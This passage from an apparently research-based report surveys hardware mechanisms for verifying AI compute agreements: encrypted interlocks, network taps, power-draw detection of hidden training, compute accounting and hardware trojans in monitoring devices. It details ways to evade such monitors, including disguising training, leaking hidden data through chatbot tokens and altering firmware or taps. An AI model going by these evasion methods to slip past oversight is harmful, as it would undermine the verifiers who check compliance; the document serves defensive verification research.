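2. Each guarantee processor reads the map and lists the devices it will send data to.
3. It obtains their public keys, either from a table that it stores or from an outside authority. The authority can also approve or refuse each connection and limit its speed or duration.
4. It creates a random session key and loads it into the hardware that encrypts its outgoing data.
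5. It encrypts the session key with the public key of each approved recipient, and sends each recipient its copy.
6. The recipients decrypt the session key and can check that the sender has approval to communicate with them.
7. They load the key into the hardware that decrypts incoming data, and the job can start.

If the operator declares a cluster of 1,000 accelerators and secretly connects another 9,000, the extra chips will receive only unreadable data. A verifier can therefore learn the size of the cluster without relying on reports from the accelerators. This holds only if the enclosures work and the accelerators have no other connection.

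Each sender uses a single session key for all its recipients, so that it can encrypt data only once when sending it to many chips, as AI training often requires. But an attacker who breaks into one device gets the session keys of every device that sends data to it, and could read their messages or forge new ones. To expose forgeries, each sender could occasionally sign a fingerprint of its recent messages with its private key, which it never shares.

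The choice in step 3 determines who controls the cluster. An outside authority could stop new jobs by refusing its approval. A stored table avoids this, but the accelerator's manufacturer would normally supply it, so the parties would again need their own copies of the device keys to compare.

Encryption also causes difficulties for switches that do some of the computing. Nvidia's SHARP technology, for example, lets network switches process data on its way between accelerators. To process encrypted data, the switches would need their own guarantee processors.

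### What the encryption costs

Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost for an H100 GPU using AES-GCM, a standard method that hides data and detects any changes to it. They assume about 50 operations to encrypt each byte and about 25 more to protect it against changes. If a link carries *B* bytes a second and the GPU performs 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, encrypting all the traffic requires this share of the GPU's computing power:

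75*B* / (1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup>)

| Traffic | Speed | Share of an H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| GPU to its own memory | 3,000 GB/s | 11.4% |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 3.4% |
| PCIe, the route to the wider network | 128 GB/s | 0.5% |
| One 800-gigabit NIC | 100 GB/s | 0.4% |

The paper's PCIe calculation mistakenly shows the memory speed (3,000 GB/s) instead of the PCIe speed (128 GB/s), but its answer of about 0.5% is correct for the PCIe speed. The last row uses the same formula for a modern NIC.

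These figures are rough because an H100 reaches 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second when it multiplies matrices in low precision, and encryption uses a different kind of arithmetic. A real system would probably use separate encryption hardware, so the percentages are a guide to how much extra circuitry and power it might need, not how much slower the GPU would run. The hardware can do most of the encryption work before the data arrives, which keeps delays short.

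Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would ordinarily accept an extra cost of 1% to 2%, or about 5% if regulations required it. On that basis, almost anyone could afford encryption at the NIC, but developers would probably encrypt NVLink traffic only if the law required it. A guarantee processor too slow to authenticate all the data could authenticate a random part of it.

### Taps that only copy the traffic

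A tap is less intrusive than an interlock because it leaves the original data flow unchanged. Baker and colleagues consider two places for it. The first is next to the accelerator, on its connections to memory or to other accelerators. These links carry around a terabyte (1,000 GB) a second or more, the memory is in the same package as the chip, and NVLink, which connects Nvidia accelerators, is proprietary. Adding taps would require modifying some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre, which outsiders could hardly do without the vendor's help.

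The second place is at the NICs, cables or switches between servers. Speeds there are closer to 100 GB/s, and the equipment is more modular and follows more open standards. But a tap there would miss everything that stays inside the server or rack. That usually includes the kernels, the small programs that an accelerator runs, because the host CPU sends them from within the same server.

Even the slower links carry too much data to store in full. At 100 GB/s, one such link could carry about 259,000 TB in 30 days, so a tap with 10 TB of storage could keep only about one byte in 26,000.

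Sampling isn't a serious weakness in itself. If 1% of the traffic came from a hidden job, 500 random samples would have a better than 99% chance of including some of it. Recognising the job is much harder, because each sample is just a block of numbers.

A verifier could interpret the samples by working out what traffic the declared program should produce and comparing it with the recording, or by trying to reconstruct the program from the recorded kernels and data. Baker and colleagues call matching traffic to code "an unsolved problem". It might become easier if the operator had to send specially formatted information to the taps while the job was running.

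Taps that can also send data would allow a simpler test. The tap fills most of the cluster's memory with random numbers and then requests them back. If the cluster returns them correctly, its memory had little room for a hidden model at that moment. The verifier must know how much memory the chips really have, but doesn't need to understand their calculations.

If the accelerators encrypt their traffic, the verifier also needs the keys. Baker and colleagues suggest giving them only to analysis chips that the operator supervises, which requires accelerators that allow the keys to be extracted. If they don't, the operator could turn on confidential computing only for occasional tests on a few machines, but would lose its protection during ordinary work.

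Precise monitoring might require a tap for every accelerator, or millions of devices. Nvidia alone was expected to ship 1.5 million to 2 million H100s in 2024. A verifier using one tap per server or rack would need far fewer taps but would get larger errors. Baker and colleagues think this kind of monitoring suits agreements that can tolerate a small amount of undeclared computing.

### A tap at the edge of the data centre

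Cankaya and colleagues monitor only the connections between the data centre and the outside world, which avoids the difficult links inside the cluster. They aim to stop an operator from secretly getting the results of undeclared work out of the building.

The gateway device overwrites parts of each message's header that could carry a hidden signal, and releases messages on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry one either. It then calculates hashes, or digital fingerprints, of the contents and sends only those to the verifier. Later, the verifier can pick any hash and require the operator to reproduce the matching data in a secure facility. The device has to hash blocks larger than a single word fragment of a chatbot's answer, because otherwise the verifier could work out the answer by trying all 200,000 or so possible fragments for each hash.

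The device does not need a processor that both sides trust. The operator and the verifier each supply some of the processors, and optical splitters, which divide a beam of light without electronics, let each side check what the other's processors send. When the device needs random numbers, both sides commit to a number before either reveals one, and the device combines the two so that neither side can choose the result.

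The chip vendor has no part in recording this evidence, but re-running the work may still require its chips. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the verifier could monitor those chips' connections in the same way to prevent secret communication, or could emulate the chips in software.

However, a tap at the edge of a cluster does not reveal what happens inside it. An operator could train a forbidden model and send out only a short conclusion, or hide the model itself in ordinary chatbot answers. Existing methods of checking AI work by re-running it tolerate small differences, which leaves room for about 0.1 bits of hidden data in each token, the unit of text that a model produces. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak about 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a 1 TB model in less than three days. If the verifier could reproduce the work exactly,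 this channel would almost disappear. An operator could also send signals by faking hardware failures, but this would carry only about 1,000 bits a day.

Storage would be a relatively small expense, even in a deliberately pessimistic case where the operator of 100,000 GPUs had to keep 1,260 petabytes of data for a year (a petabyte is 1,000 TB). The drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

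### Prototypes and tests

Some parts of these systems exist, but the published tests are far from a working interlock in a large cluster. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that measures power use in detail. It measures from outside and does not control the accelerator's data. Cankaya and colleagues also list Petrie's 2025 proposal for a memory chiplet that monitors an accelerator's memory traffic, and TamperSec's tamper-proof enclosures.

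Cankaya and colleagues' software simulation of their gateway runs at about 39 megabits a second. They estimate that a data centre with 100,000 GPUs could send out about 320,000 megabits a second, roughly 8,000 times as much. Other researchers have built equipment that cleans message headers at 100,000 megabits a second, and Germany's stock exchange uses dozens of programmable taps to record trading, so the gap is less worrying than it looks. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team to need a few months to build a demonstration device. Specialists would then have to attack the device, and the simulation provides little evidence of how well it would resist them.

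### Where the vendor comes back in

A monitoring device on the network path needs little help from the vendor to establish which machines communicated, when, and how much data they exchanged. It needs much more help to determine what the accelerators calculated.

A guarantee processor on a NIC still depends on the chip vendor when it reads the accelerator's memory, which it needs to do to check work that never crosses the network. Nvidia lets other companies' devices read this memory, but the data has to come through the GPU, and Nvidia's firmware can access the GPU's memory controllers. Altered firmware might therefore supply false contents. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025, Nvidia's confidential computing also blocked these reads, so an operator who turned it on would have disabled the independent check.

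A developer's program becomes a set of kernels, which Nvidia's proprietary drivers translate into instructions for the chip. A verifier who reads the kernels therefore also has to trust the vendor about what the chip does with them. Baker and colleagues propose testing this by re-running a random sample of kernels on secured chips, but if those chips came from the same vendor, they could have the same backdoor.

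Petrie and Aarne would instead have the guarantee processor recalculate a small, random part of each result itself. If it had the true inputs and outputs, it could catch a false result whether or not the accelerator could be trusted. But it gets many of those inputs and outputs by reading the accelerator's memory. To cheat, someone would have to fake memory contents that matched the real network traffic, and keep doing so throughout the job. Petrie and Aarne leave open how hard that would be, which largely determines how much a NIC-based interlock depends on trusting the vendor.

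Counting computation has a similar weakness. The lists that interlocks exchange would prevent double counting, but each interlock still needs a count for its own accelerator. If that count comes from the chip's performance counters, the vendor's firmware could understate every entry. Petrie and Aarne also suggest estimating the count from the kernels or from power use, and a power meter would at least not rely on the chip's own reports.

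Finally, the vendor controls the fastest links. An outside company can make a NIC to published network standards, but it would need Nvidia's cooperation to put a device on NVLink. This matters more as racks grow, because more of each job stays inside them. If the operator also bought its network equipment from the chip vendor, outsiders would have even fewer places to connect.

Monitoring from outside may be the only option for accelerators with no security features. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) say that methods independent of the type of chip might cover these accelerators, but that nobody yet knows whether the methods work in every case. Where checks leave too much doubt, they propose that the operator switch the accelerators off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. This needs no help from the vendor, but it stops all legitimate work on them.

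## Sensors that do not rely on the chip's own reports

An inspector can check that an accelerator is off by measuring the current in its power cable. When the accelerator is on, the same measurement can reveal something about what it is doing. Every calculation takes energy, which reaches the chip as electric current and leaves it as heat, and the switching circuits also give off weak electromagnetic signals. External sensors, such as a clamp around a cable, an antenna, or a thermal camera beside the rack, measure these effects.

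External readings never pass through the vendor's software. An Nvidia GPU reports its own power use, temperature and clock speed, but those figures travel from sensors inside the chip, through Nvidia's firmware and driver, to a program on the operator's server. Nvidia could alter them in its firmware or driver, and the operator could alter them on the server. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) points out that an operator could also replay readings from a permitted job while a hidden one runs. To falsify the readings from a current clamp on the power cable, someone would have to change what the chip does or interfere with the clamp.

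A current reading contains much less information than a log, because it doesn't name the program or the model. Researchers have mostly used such readings to tell training from inference and estimate how much computation a chip has done.

### Recognising training

Training repeats three steps: the model processes some data, the software works out how each weight should change, and then it updates the weights. Inference needs only the first step. The update depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic, so the chip's power draw briefly dips. This dip helps to identify training from outside the chip.

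Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces at ten million readings a second. The GPU ran 17 language models, in both training and inference, and 25 non-AI workloads. Their software correctly sorted 97% of the traces into training, inference and non-AI work, even though it had no earlier examples of the models in the test. Accuracy barely changed when they reduced the number of readings 256-fold, so a slower instrument might be good enough.

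They then made 680 more recordings in which they disguised training as inference in four ways. To simulate a disguise the software had not seen, they tested it on each one after fitting it to the other three. It detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises but only 48% to 88% under the fourth. An extra rule that looks for the power dip raised the lowest figure to 98%, but they designed the rule with that disguise in mind, so the improvement is weak evidence that the software would detect a new one. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

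Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, reached 98.2% accuracy without an external instrument. Once a second, their software takes nine readings that Nvidia GPUs report about themselves, including power, temperature and memory use. They tested it in 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. When they left one GPU model out of the fitting and tested on it, accuracy on undisguised work stayed above 99%. The software did worst against disguises they built with full knowledge of an earlier version, detecting 43% to 87% of them.

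This evidence is much broader than any yet collected with external sensors, but it holds only if the readings are genuine. Rahman and Tajdari say a real system would need a tamper-resistant way to read the counters, signatures on the readings, and secure boot for the monitoring software. All three protect against the operator, and the first two depend on the vendor's firmware and keys. That may be enough for a cloud company checking its own customers, but it may not satisfy a foreign verifier.

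An external sensor could help such a verifier test the chip's reports. Rahman and Tajdari ran 49 workloads on one desktop computer and compared the GPU's reported power with readings from a smart plug on the computer's mains supply. A verifier could make the same comparison in a data centre with a better meter. If altered firmware understated power use by a fifth, the two sets of figures would disagree, and the verifier could see this without working out what the chip was doing. False figures for memory use would be harder to catch this way.

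### Comparing the current with declared work

Both research teams fitted their software to labelled examples of training, so a disguise that nobody anticipated may get past it. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead fitted a model only to the work that an operator had declared. The declared work had three parts: reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. The method works as follows:

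1. The verifier records the current while the GPU does each kind of declared work, and software summarises every five-second window with 25 measurements of the signal's shape.
2. The verifier fits a model that scores how much any new window differs from those recordings.
3. A second set of declared recordings fixes the threshold, at a score that only 5% of their windows exceed.
4. During monitoring, an alarm starts when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

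Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways, although it had been given no examples of any of them. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid training among declared inference in 188 episodes lasting five seconds to four minutes. The monitor detected all of them, if we include the 47 in which an alarm was already active when the episode began, as Kimpson did. The median delay was 3.0 seconds.

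The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for all but 28 minutes of that time. It raised no false alarms in those 28 minutes, but such a short test can't rule out a rate of six an hour. Even one false alarm per GPU every 8.8 hours would mean about 1,100 an hour in a data centre with 10,000 monitored GPUs. A verifier would need some way to combine the alarms, and Kimpson did not test one.

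An alarm also means only that the GPU did something undeclared. When the GPU ran test programs unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. The method therefore suits an agreement under which operators must declare everything they run. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but does not prove a violation.

The experiment had other limitations. The GPU ran a language model with 168 million parameters, while leading models are far larger and spread across many GPUs. The disguises did not adapt to the detector and did not include the one that had worked best in the two earlier studies. The probe was also easy to fit because this version of the H200 is a plug-in card with its own power cable. Where the vendor mounts several accelerators on one board, there may be no separate cable to clamp.

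The method's main weakness is its recordings of declared work, which Kimpson calls the reference. If the verifier forgets to record one kind of declared work, the monitor raises alarms whenever the operator does it. With a reference that contained only text generation, for example, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle. This failure is obvious. But if the operator runs some training while the verifier is recording, the monitor can treat later training as normal. It then misses the hidden work and raises no alarms on declared work, so it appears to be working correctly. An honest mistake can have the same effect. When Kimpson used idle recordings to set the threshold but not to fit the model, the threshold rose so high that the monitor missed all 188 episodes.

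### Metering a whole data centre

A probe on every GPU would require thousands of instruments in each data centre. A meter on the supply to a rack or building would be simpler, but the amount of power alone reveals little. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that a site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts. An electricity company would notice a load of that size but couldn't tell from it that the site was running AI.

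The rhythm of power use may reveal more. In a large training run, all the accelerators compute at the same time and then exchange results, roughly once a second, so their power use rises and falls together. Inference has no regular rhythm because requests arrive at random. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) introduces software that searches for the training rhythm and follows it as it speeds up or slows down. The paper also tried two simpler tests that look for a fixed frequency, and the better one's detection rate fell from 98% to 23% when the rhythm drifted.

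In simulations where the operator did not try to hide training runs, the software detected at least 96% of them from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection fell to 32%, because each average covered most of a cycle. A meter that records energy use only for billing would therefore not work.

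Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight ways of hiding the beat. The only one that worked well hid training in up to 73% of five-minute samples, but the software still detected at least 87% of the runs over a full day. In tests with a small language model, this method also required 93% to 267% more computation to get the same training result.

None of the power readings came from a real data centre, because companies keep such measurements private. The simulated training was based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to design the simulated inference themselves and could not check it. Some legitimate work, such as processing large batches of requests, may also have a regular beat. Equipment that smooths the power supply could hide the beat from the meter, and a data centre might install it for the sake of the grid. The verifier would then have to put a meter between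 that equipment and the accelerators.

A building meter needs almost nothing from the chip vendor, but the vendor's design still affects the signal. On a single A100, Kimpson and colleagues found a slow oscillation caused by the card's power management. Its frequency was within the range their software searches. They suggest keeping a list of such patterns for each facility. If a firmware update changed the power management, the verifier would presumably have to revise the list.

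### Compute accounting

Even a perfect training detector would not show how much computation an operator had done. Compute accounting tries to establish this by comparing the total estimated from sensor readings with the total the operator declared.

Suppose a cluster has 1,000 accelerators and runs for 30 days, which gives 720,000 accelerator-hours. Power readings suggest that the accelerators were busy for 600,000 of those hours, but the operator declares jobs that took only 500,000. The operator must then account for the other 100,000. A dishonest operator could hide the difference by claiming that the declared jobs took 600,000 accelerator-hours, so the verifier also has to check how many the jobs actually take.

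Baker and colleagues propose checking declared training work on a trusted cluster, a small group of accelerators that both sides can physically secure. The operator saves copies of the model during training, and the verifier re-runs selected stretches from one copy to the next. This tests whether the declared work gives the declared result, and how long it takes. If the operator claims 12 hours for a stretch that takes 10 on the same kind of accelerator, the declared time is 20% too high. The trusted cluster can be small because re-running 0.1% of the work of 10,000 accelerators would take only about ten. But the operator might prepare code or data that passes the re-run without being what the operator claims, and Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to develop tests for this.

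The other difficulty is converting power into computation. The energy that one operation takes depends on the precision of the numbers, their values and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much this matters on Nvidia's A100. They assumed that the verifier could confirm that the declared work really ran, and at what precision. The most hidden work that a power reading can then fail to exclude is:

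*H* = [(*r*<sub>high</sub> − *r*<sub>low</sub>) × *D* + Δ*P*] / *r*<sub>hidden</sub>

*D* is the rate of declared work, *r*<sub>high</sub> and *r*<sub>low</sub> are the most and least energy that a declared operation might take, Δ*P* is the uncertainty about the power the GPU uses for everything else, and *r*<sub>hidden</sub> is the least energy that a hidden operation might take.

Kimpson and colleagues assumed that the declared work would run at a precision at which an A100 can do at most 312 trillion operations a second. A declared job that uses 42% of that would do 131 trillion a second. They found that each operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), so the job would draw between 144 and 287 watts. Everything else on the GPU would draw another 60 to 101 watts. An honest operator's meter could therefore show anything from 204 to 388 watts.

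A cheat can make the declared job use as little energy as possible and use the remaining 184 watts for hidden work. The hidden operations that used the least energy took 0.51 picojoules each, so 184 watts could power 361 trillion of them a second, or 116% of the GPU's full speed at the declared precision. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use less precise numbers, which the chip processes faster. Declaring more work would not help the cheat, since it would leave the GPU less time for hidden work.

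This is a worst case, and no single job may be able to reach all the extremes at once. When Kimpson and colleagues tried it on a real GPU, they hid work equal to 41% of its capacity behind a total energy reading that matched an honest run. A verifier with only a power meter and the declared precision could therefore miss at least that much. Each further piece of knowledge lowers the limit:

| What the verifier knows | Hidden work it cannot exclude, as a share of the GPU's capacity |
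|---|---|
| Total power, and the precision of the declared work | 116% |
| Also the energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at the same clock speed | 34% |
| Also that hidden work costs at least as much energy as a language-model workload they measured | 7.1% |
| Also that the GPU was warm and loaded throughout | 5.9% |

Re-running the work makes a large difference only if the verifier knows the clock speed of the operator's chip. A faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, which Kimpson and colleagues estimate could change the energy per operation by about half. If the clock speed is unknown, the limit stays at about 100% even after the re-run. The chip could report its own clock speed, but the verifier would then rely on the vendor again. An antenna beside the rack might also be able to detect it. Neither method is ready for use.

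The last two rows depend on assumptions about how someone would cheat rather than on measurements of the cluster. The third row rests on the assumption that anyone hiding useful work would run something like the two examples Kimpson and colleagues measured, which used about five times as much energy per operation as the least energy-intensive work possible. They don't claim that all useful work uses this much energy.

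### Where the vendor still matters

Compute accounting requires knowing how fast the accelerators can run, and that figure usually comes from the vendor. Suppose the vendor secretly supplied the operator with chips that ran 20% faster than the specification, while the verifier's trusted cluster had ordinary ones. Work that took the operator 10 hours would take the verifier 12. The operator could then declare 600,000 accelerator-hours for jobs that took it only 500,000, and the verifier's re-runs would seem to confirm the declaration.

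A verifier could make this harder by choosing the chips for the trusted cluster at random from the operator's own. It could also run its own speed tests, but these show only that a chip can reach a certain speed and can't rule out a faster mode. Kimpson and colleagues measured 247 trillion operations a second on the A100, well below Nvidia's figure of 312 trillion. To rule out a hidden mode, the verifier would still have to compare the chips with known ones or examine their circuits.

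The energy figures in the worked example also came from Nvidia, because Kimpson and colleagues read them from the GPU's built-in energy counter rather than an external meter. They had to assume an error of 5% because Nvidia publishes no accuracy figure for that counter on the A100. If the counter overstated the energy used by hidden work, the limits in the table would be too low. Kimpson and colleagues name repeating the measurements with a meter on the power supply as a natural next step, which would help settle this. The results would then depend on the meter's accuracy and its maker's honesty.

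Reference recordings also depend on the vendor, because the verifier makes them on the vendor's chip, whose firmware controls the clock and power use. An ordinary firmware update might change the signal and set off false alarms. Firmware that the vendor wrote to help someone cheat might make training resemble declared work, and the monitor would not raise an alarm.

Kimpson's proposed checks are aimed at the operator, but some of them would help here too:

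- Inspectors should be present for the recordings and make sure that no training takes place.
- They should record on several days. In one check, a reference from a single session flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days.
- They should test the monitor on declared work that they kept out of the reference.
- They should sometimes run known training and confirm that the monitor flags it. One of the monitors that had failed silently flagged only 0.17% of such training.

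The last check could expose firmware that disguises all training, whoever wrote it, but not firmware that disguises only certain jobs. Kimpson also found that a monitor with a corrupted reference could still flag obvious training but miss training mixed with inference, so the test runs have to resemble what a cheater would actually do.

A trusted cluster built from the same vendor's chips would share any backdoor in them. Using another make of chip avoids this but makes the energy comparison less exact. Kimpson and colleagues found that four A100s agreed with one another to within 2% to 3%, and the 34% in the table assumes a difference of about that size. For chips from different vendors, they assumed a difference four times as large, and the limit rose to 54%. Different makes also round numbers differently, so their results would be unlikely to match exactly. A verifier could re-run most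 samples on the vendor's chips, for precision, and repeat a few on another make to look for signs of a backdoor.

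## Trust in the supply chain of monitoring devices

A second make of chip can help expose a backdoor in the first, but the verifier has to trust whoever made the second. Power meters, network taps and guarantee processors raise the same problem because they contain their own chips. Engineers design those chips, often using circuit blocks from other firms. Software turns the design into a layout, a foundry makes the chips, and another company assembles them into a device.

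Levine writes in *The Die is Cast* (2020) that one semiconductor company can have more than 16,000 suppliers. Some suppliers will sell fake parts. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits US government programmes for Congress, set up a fictitious company and asked for quotes on military-grade chips with part numbers that did not exist. It received at least 40 offers from vendors in China, and a handful of vendors sent it bogus parts.

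### Two opposed fears

The operator has to let an outsider's device into a building that holds its most valuable models. Baker and colleagues warn that a tap or sensor could have hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. For example, a tap might copy a model's weights, or an interlock might block all traffic when it receives a secret signal. The verifier fears that a device will pass every test and then fail to record a forbidden training run.

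If the verifier supplies the monitoring device, it can choose a maker it trusts, but the operator has more reason to suspect spying. If the operator supplies the device, it has less reason to fear spying, but the verifier has more reason to suspect a blind spot. The operator will also have physical access to the device for years, regardless of who made it.

Both sides could accept the same device if each could check that it follows an agreed design and does nothing else. Chips are much harder to check this way than software.

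### How hardware trojans work

A hardware trojan is a hidden malicious change to a chip's design or manufacture. Levine describes opportunities to make such changes or substitute parts at every stage of production.

| Stage | Who could interfere | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Design | A designer, a supplier of circuit blocks or the maker of the design software | Extra circuits that are not in the specification |
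| Fabrication | The foundry, or somebody with access to its files | Altered masks (the patterns used to print circuits) or a different mix of chemicals |
| Assembly and delivery | The assembler, or anyone who handles the device on its way to the buyer | A counterfeit chip, or an extra chip on the circuit board |

A trojan might leak information, give an outsider access, shut the chip down or make it wear out early. Some are always active, while others activate only after a trigger, such as a particular date or an incoming signal.

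A trigger makes a trojan very hard to find by testing. Suppose a network tap stops recording when a particular 64-bit number passes through it. A tester who tried a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try them all, and wouldn't know that the trigger was a number. Levine explains that standard tests can catch changes to a chip's known functions but not added functions, because the testers don't know what to look for.

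Testers can also compare a chip's power use and timing with those of a chip they know to be good. But they may not have such a chip, and small natural differences between chips of the same design can hide the effect of a small trojan.

### Why a published design is not enough

A verifier can compare a firmware file with the published version by calculating a digital fingerprint of each. There is no equivalent check for circuits, because an altered chip could report the fingerprint of the published design as easily as an unaltered one. Harack and colleagues say there is no known way to prove that two advanced chips are identical, or to image all the transistors in one without destroying it.

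Even with a complete set of images, the verifier would still have to look for backdoors in the published design, compare the finished chip with the layout, and check that the layout matches the design. The last check is needed because engineers rely on software to convert the design into the layout, and somebody may have tampered with that software.

One check is to rerun the software that converts the chip's design into a layout and compare the results. But Baker and colleagues note that the software may produce a different layout each time, and that designing a modern chip can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores at once. The alternative is to reconstruct the circuit from images of the chip. Chip companies already do this when they investigate faults or patent disputes, but Baker and colleagues list matching a scanned chip to its published design as an open research problem.

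### Simple designs that both sides have checked

Baker and colleagues recommend that all parties use the same open design, keep it as simple as possible and perhaps develop it together. A simpler chip is easier to understand and inspect. According to Harack and colleagues, inspectors can reliably image older kinds of chip with a single layer and much larger features.

Old-fashioned chips are easier to check but slower. One could easily run a meter that takes two readings a second, which is enough to look for the rhythm of training in a building's power use, but it could not process the 100 GB a second that passes through a modern network card. The easiest devices to check are therefore mostly those that provide the least information about what the accelerators are doing.

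The device's software can be simple too. It needs far fewer functions than an operating system such as Linux, which has millions of lines of code and in which researchers have found more than 1,000 security flaws in recent years. Baker and colleagues note that some programs for separating users on a shared computer have only tens of thousands of lines. With so little code, engineers may be able to prove mathematically that the software meets its specification, as the developers of the seL4 operating system did in 2009.

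In a joint review, a government that finds a flaw may keep it secret and exploit it later. Harack and colleagues suggest publishing the designs and offering large prizes to anyone who finds a serious flaw. They expect this to test a design more rigorously than even the United States and China could on their own.

Designers can also arrange a chip's layout to make trojans harder to insert. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which four teams, with 23 designers in total, tried to secure layouts for a modern manufacturing process while three experts tried to insert trojans. In the contest, even highly optimised layouts had at least some weaknesses that an attacker could exploit.

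### Watching the factory

Both sides could send observers to the foundry and the assembly plant. The observers could confirm that the masks came from the agreed file, count the wafers (silicon discs that each hold many chips) and follow them until workers seal the finished devices. This would make it much harder to swap parts or add a chip to the circuit board.

Manufacturing has hundreds of steps, though, and observers can't see everything that matters. A small change in the chemicals added to the silicon can alter how a circuit behaves without changing anything visible on the factory floor. To detect such a change, observers would need to trust measurements from the foundry's own instruments.

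Trade secrets are a bigger obstacle for the most advanced chips. Harack and colleagues expect TSMC, Nvidia and their home governments to oppose joint monitoring of production, because observers might learn how to copy it. A foundry that makes older chips has fewer secrets to protect, which is another reason to keep monitoring devices simple enough to use those chips.

A verifier could instead use a foundry it already trusts. The US Defense Department has a Trusted Foundry Program for its own chips, but a Chinese operator would have no reason to trust a device from one of those foundries. Joint production avoids this problem but takes longer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could probably design and test one type of guarantee processor and enclosure in less than two years. Rival governments that had to agree on every component would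 probably need longer.

### Taking a random sample apart

Inspectors can check manufactured chips by stripping them layer by layer and comparing microscope images with the agreed layout. As *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) notes, this destroys the chips, so inspectors can check only a sample.

The formula for spot checks of an operator's records also applies to monitoring devices. If somebody has altered a fraction *f* of the devices, a random sample of *n* includes at least one altered device with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If 1% are altered, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one.

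| Share of devices altered | Sample of 100 | Sample of 300 | Sample of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 10% |

These figures assume that inspectors recognise every altered device they examine. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, found that microscope inspection can miss some altered chips, especially those with smaller features, although designers can reduce the risk in advance. If inspectors recognise only half of the altered devices they examine, the 95% falls to 78%, and they need a sample of about 600 to restore it. If they can't recognise a particular change at all, a larger sample doesn't help.

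*Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) points out that a foundry might put a trojan in only part of a batch if the benefit justified the cost of a second set of masks. Destructively inspecting a few chips would then provide little evidence about the rest.

Inspecting a random sample of devices protects the verifier better than the operator. Suppose a data centre has one tap on each of 10,000 servers. To hide work on 1% of the servers, the operator would need about 100 altered taps, and a sample of 300 would probably include at least one. The verifier can therefore choose a sample size to suit the smallest violation it cares about. For the operator, however, a single altered tap in the right place might be enough to steal a model, and a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including it. Harack and colleagues conclude that inspecting finished chips cannot protect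 against this kind of threat.

Inspection can also be slow, since a modern chip may have up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues suggest examining only the most important part of the chip, or grinding many copies down to different layers and examining them at the same time. Using many copies saves time but makes sampling much less likely to catch a trojan that only some chips contain. If the change is visible in just one of 100 layers, and inspectors photograph one layer of each chip, they have a 1% chance of noticing it in any altered chip. If 1% of chips are altered, a sample of 300 would then expose the trojan about 3% of the time, compared with 95% if inspectors examined every layer of each chip.

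### Programmable chips

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the user can configure after manufacture. It contains a large grid of similar blocks, and a configuration file determines what each block does and how the blocks connect. Petrie and Aarne suggest using FPGAs for some or all of the guarantee processor's work, because anyone could audit a public configuration file and the regular grid might make physical changes easier to spot.

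An FPGA also makes it harder to plan a trojan, because the foundry doesn't know what the chip will do or which blocks will do it. The two sides can add to this uncertainty by preparing several configurations that do the same job with different blocks, and choosing one at random after the chips arrive. A trojan aimed at particular blocks might then have nothing useful to attack.

FPGAs are slower than dedicated chips and use more power for the same work. Some of their circuits are fixed, including those that load the configuration and check its signature, and a trojan there could affect every configuration. The parties still have to agree on who may sign a new configuration file, as they do for firmware, and they usually need the FPGA maker's software to produce the file. AMD, one of the largest FPGA makers, also sells AI accelerators, so using an FPGA could make a monitoring device depend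 on an accelerator vendor again.

### Processors that vote

Petrie and Aarne also suggest putting three processors from different makers in each device. All three run the same instructions, and the device compares their outputs and accepts the majority result. Safety-critical equipment uses similar comparisons to catch random faults.

Suppose each processor gives a wrong answer with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that exactly two are wrong is 3*p*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *p*), and the chance that all three are wrong is *p*<sup>3</sup>. If wrong processors always give the same wrong answer, the vote fails with probability:

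3*p*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *p*) + *p*<sup>3</sup> = 3*p*<sup>2</sup> − 2*p*<sup>3</sup>

With *p* = 5%, this is 0.0075 − 0.00025, or about 0.7%. Three mediocre processors would do about seven times better than one.

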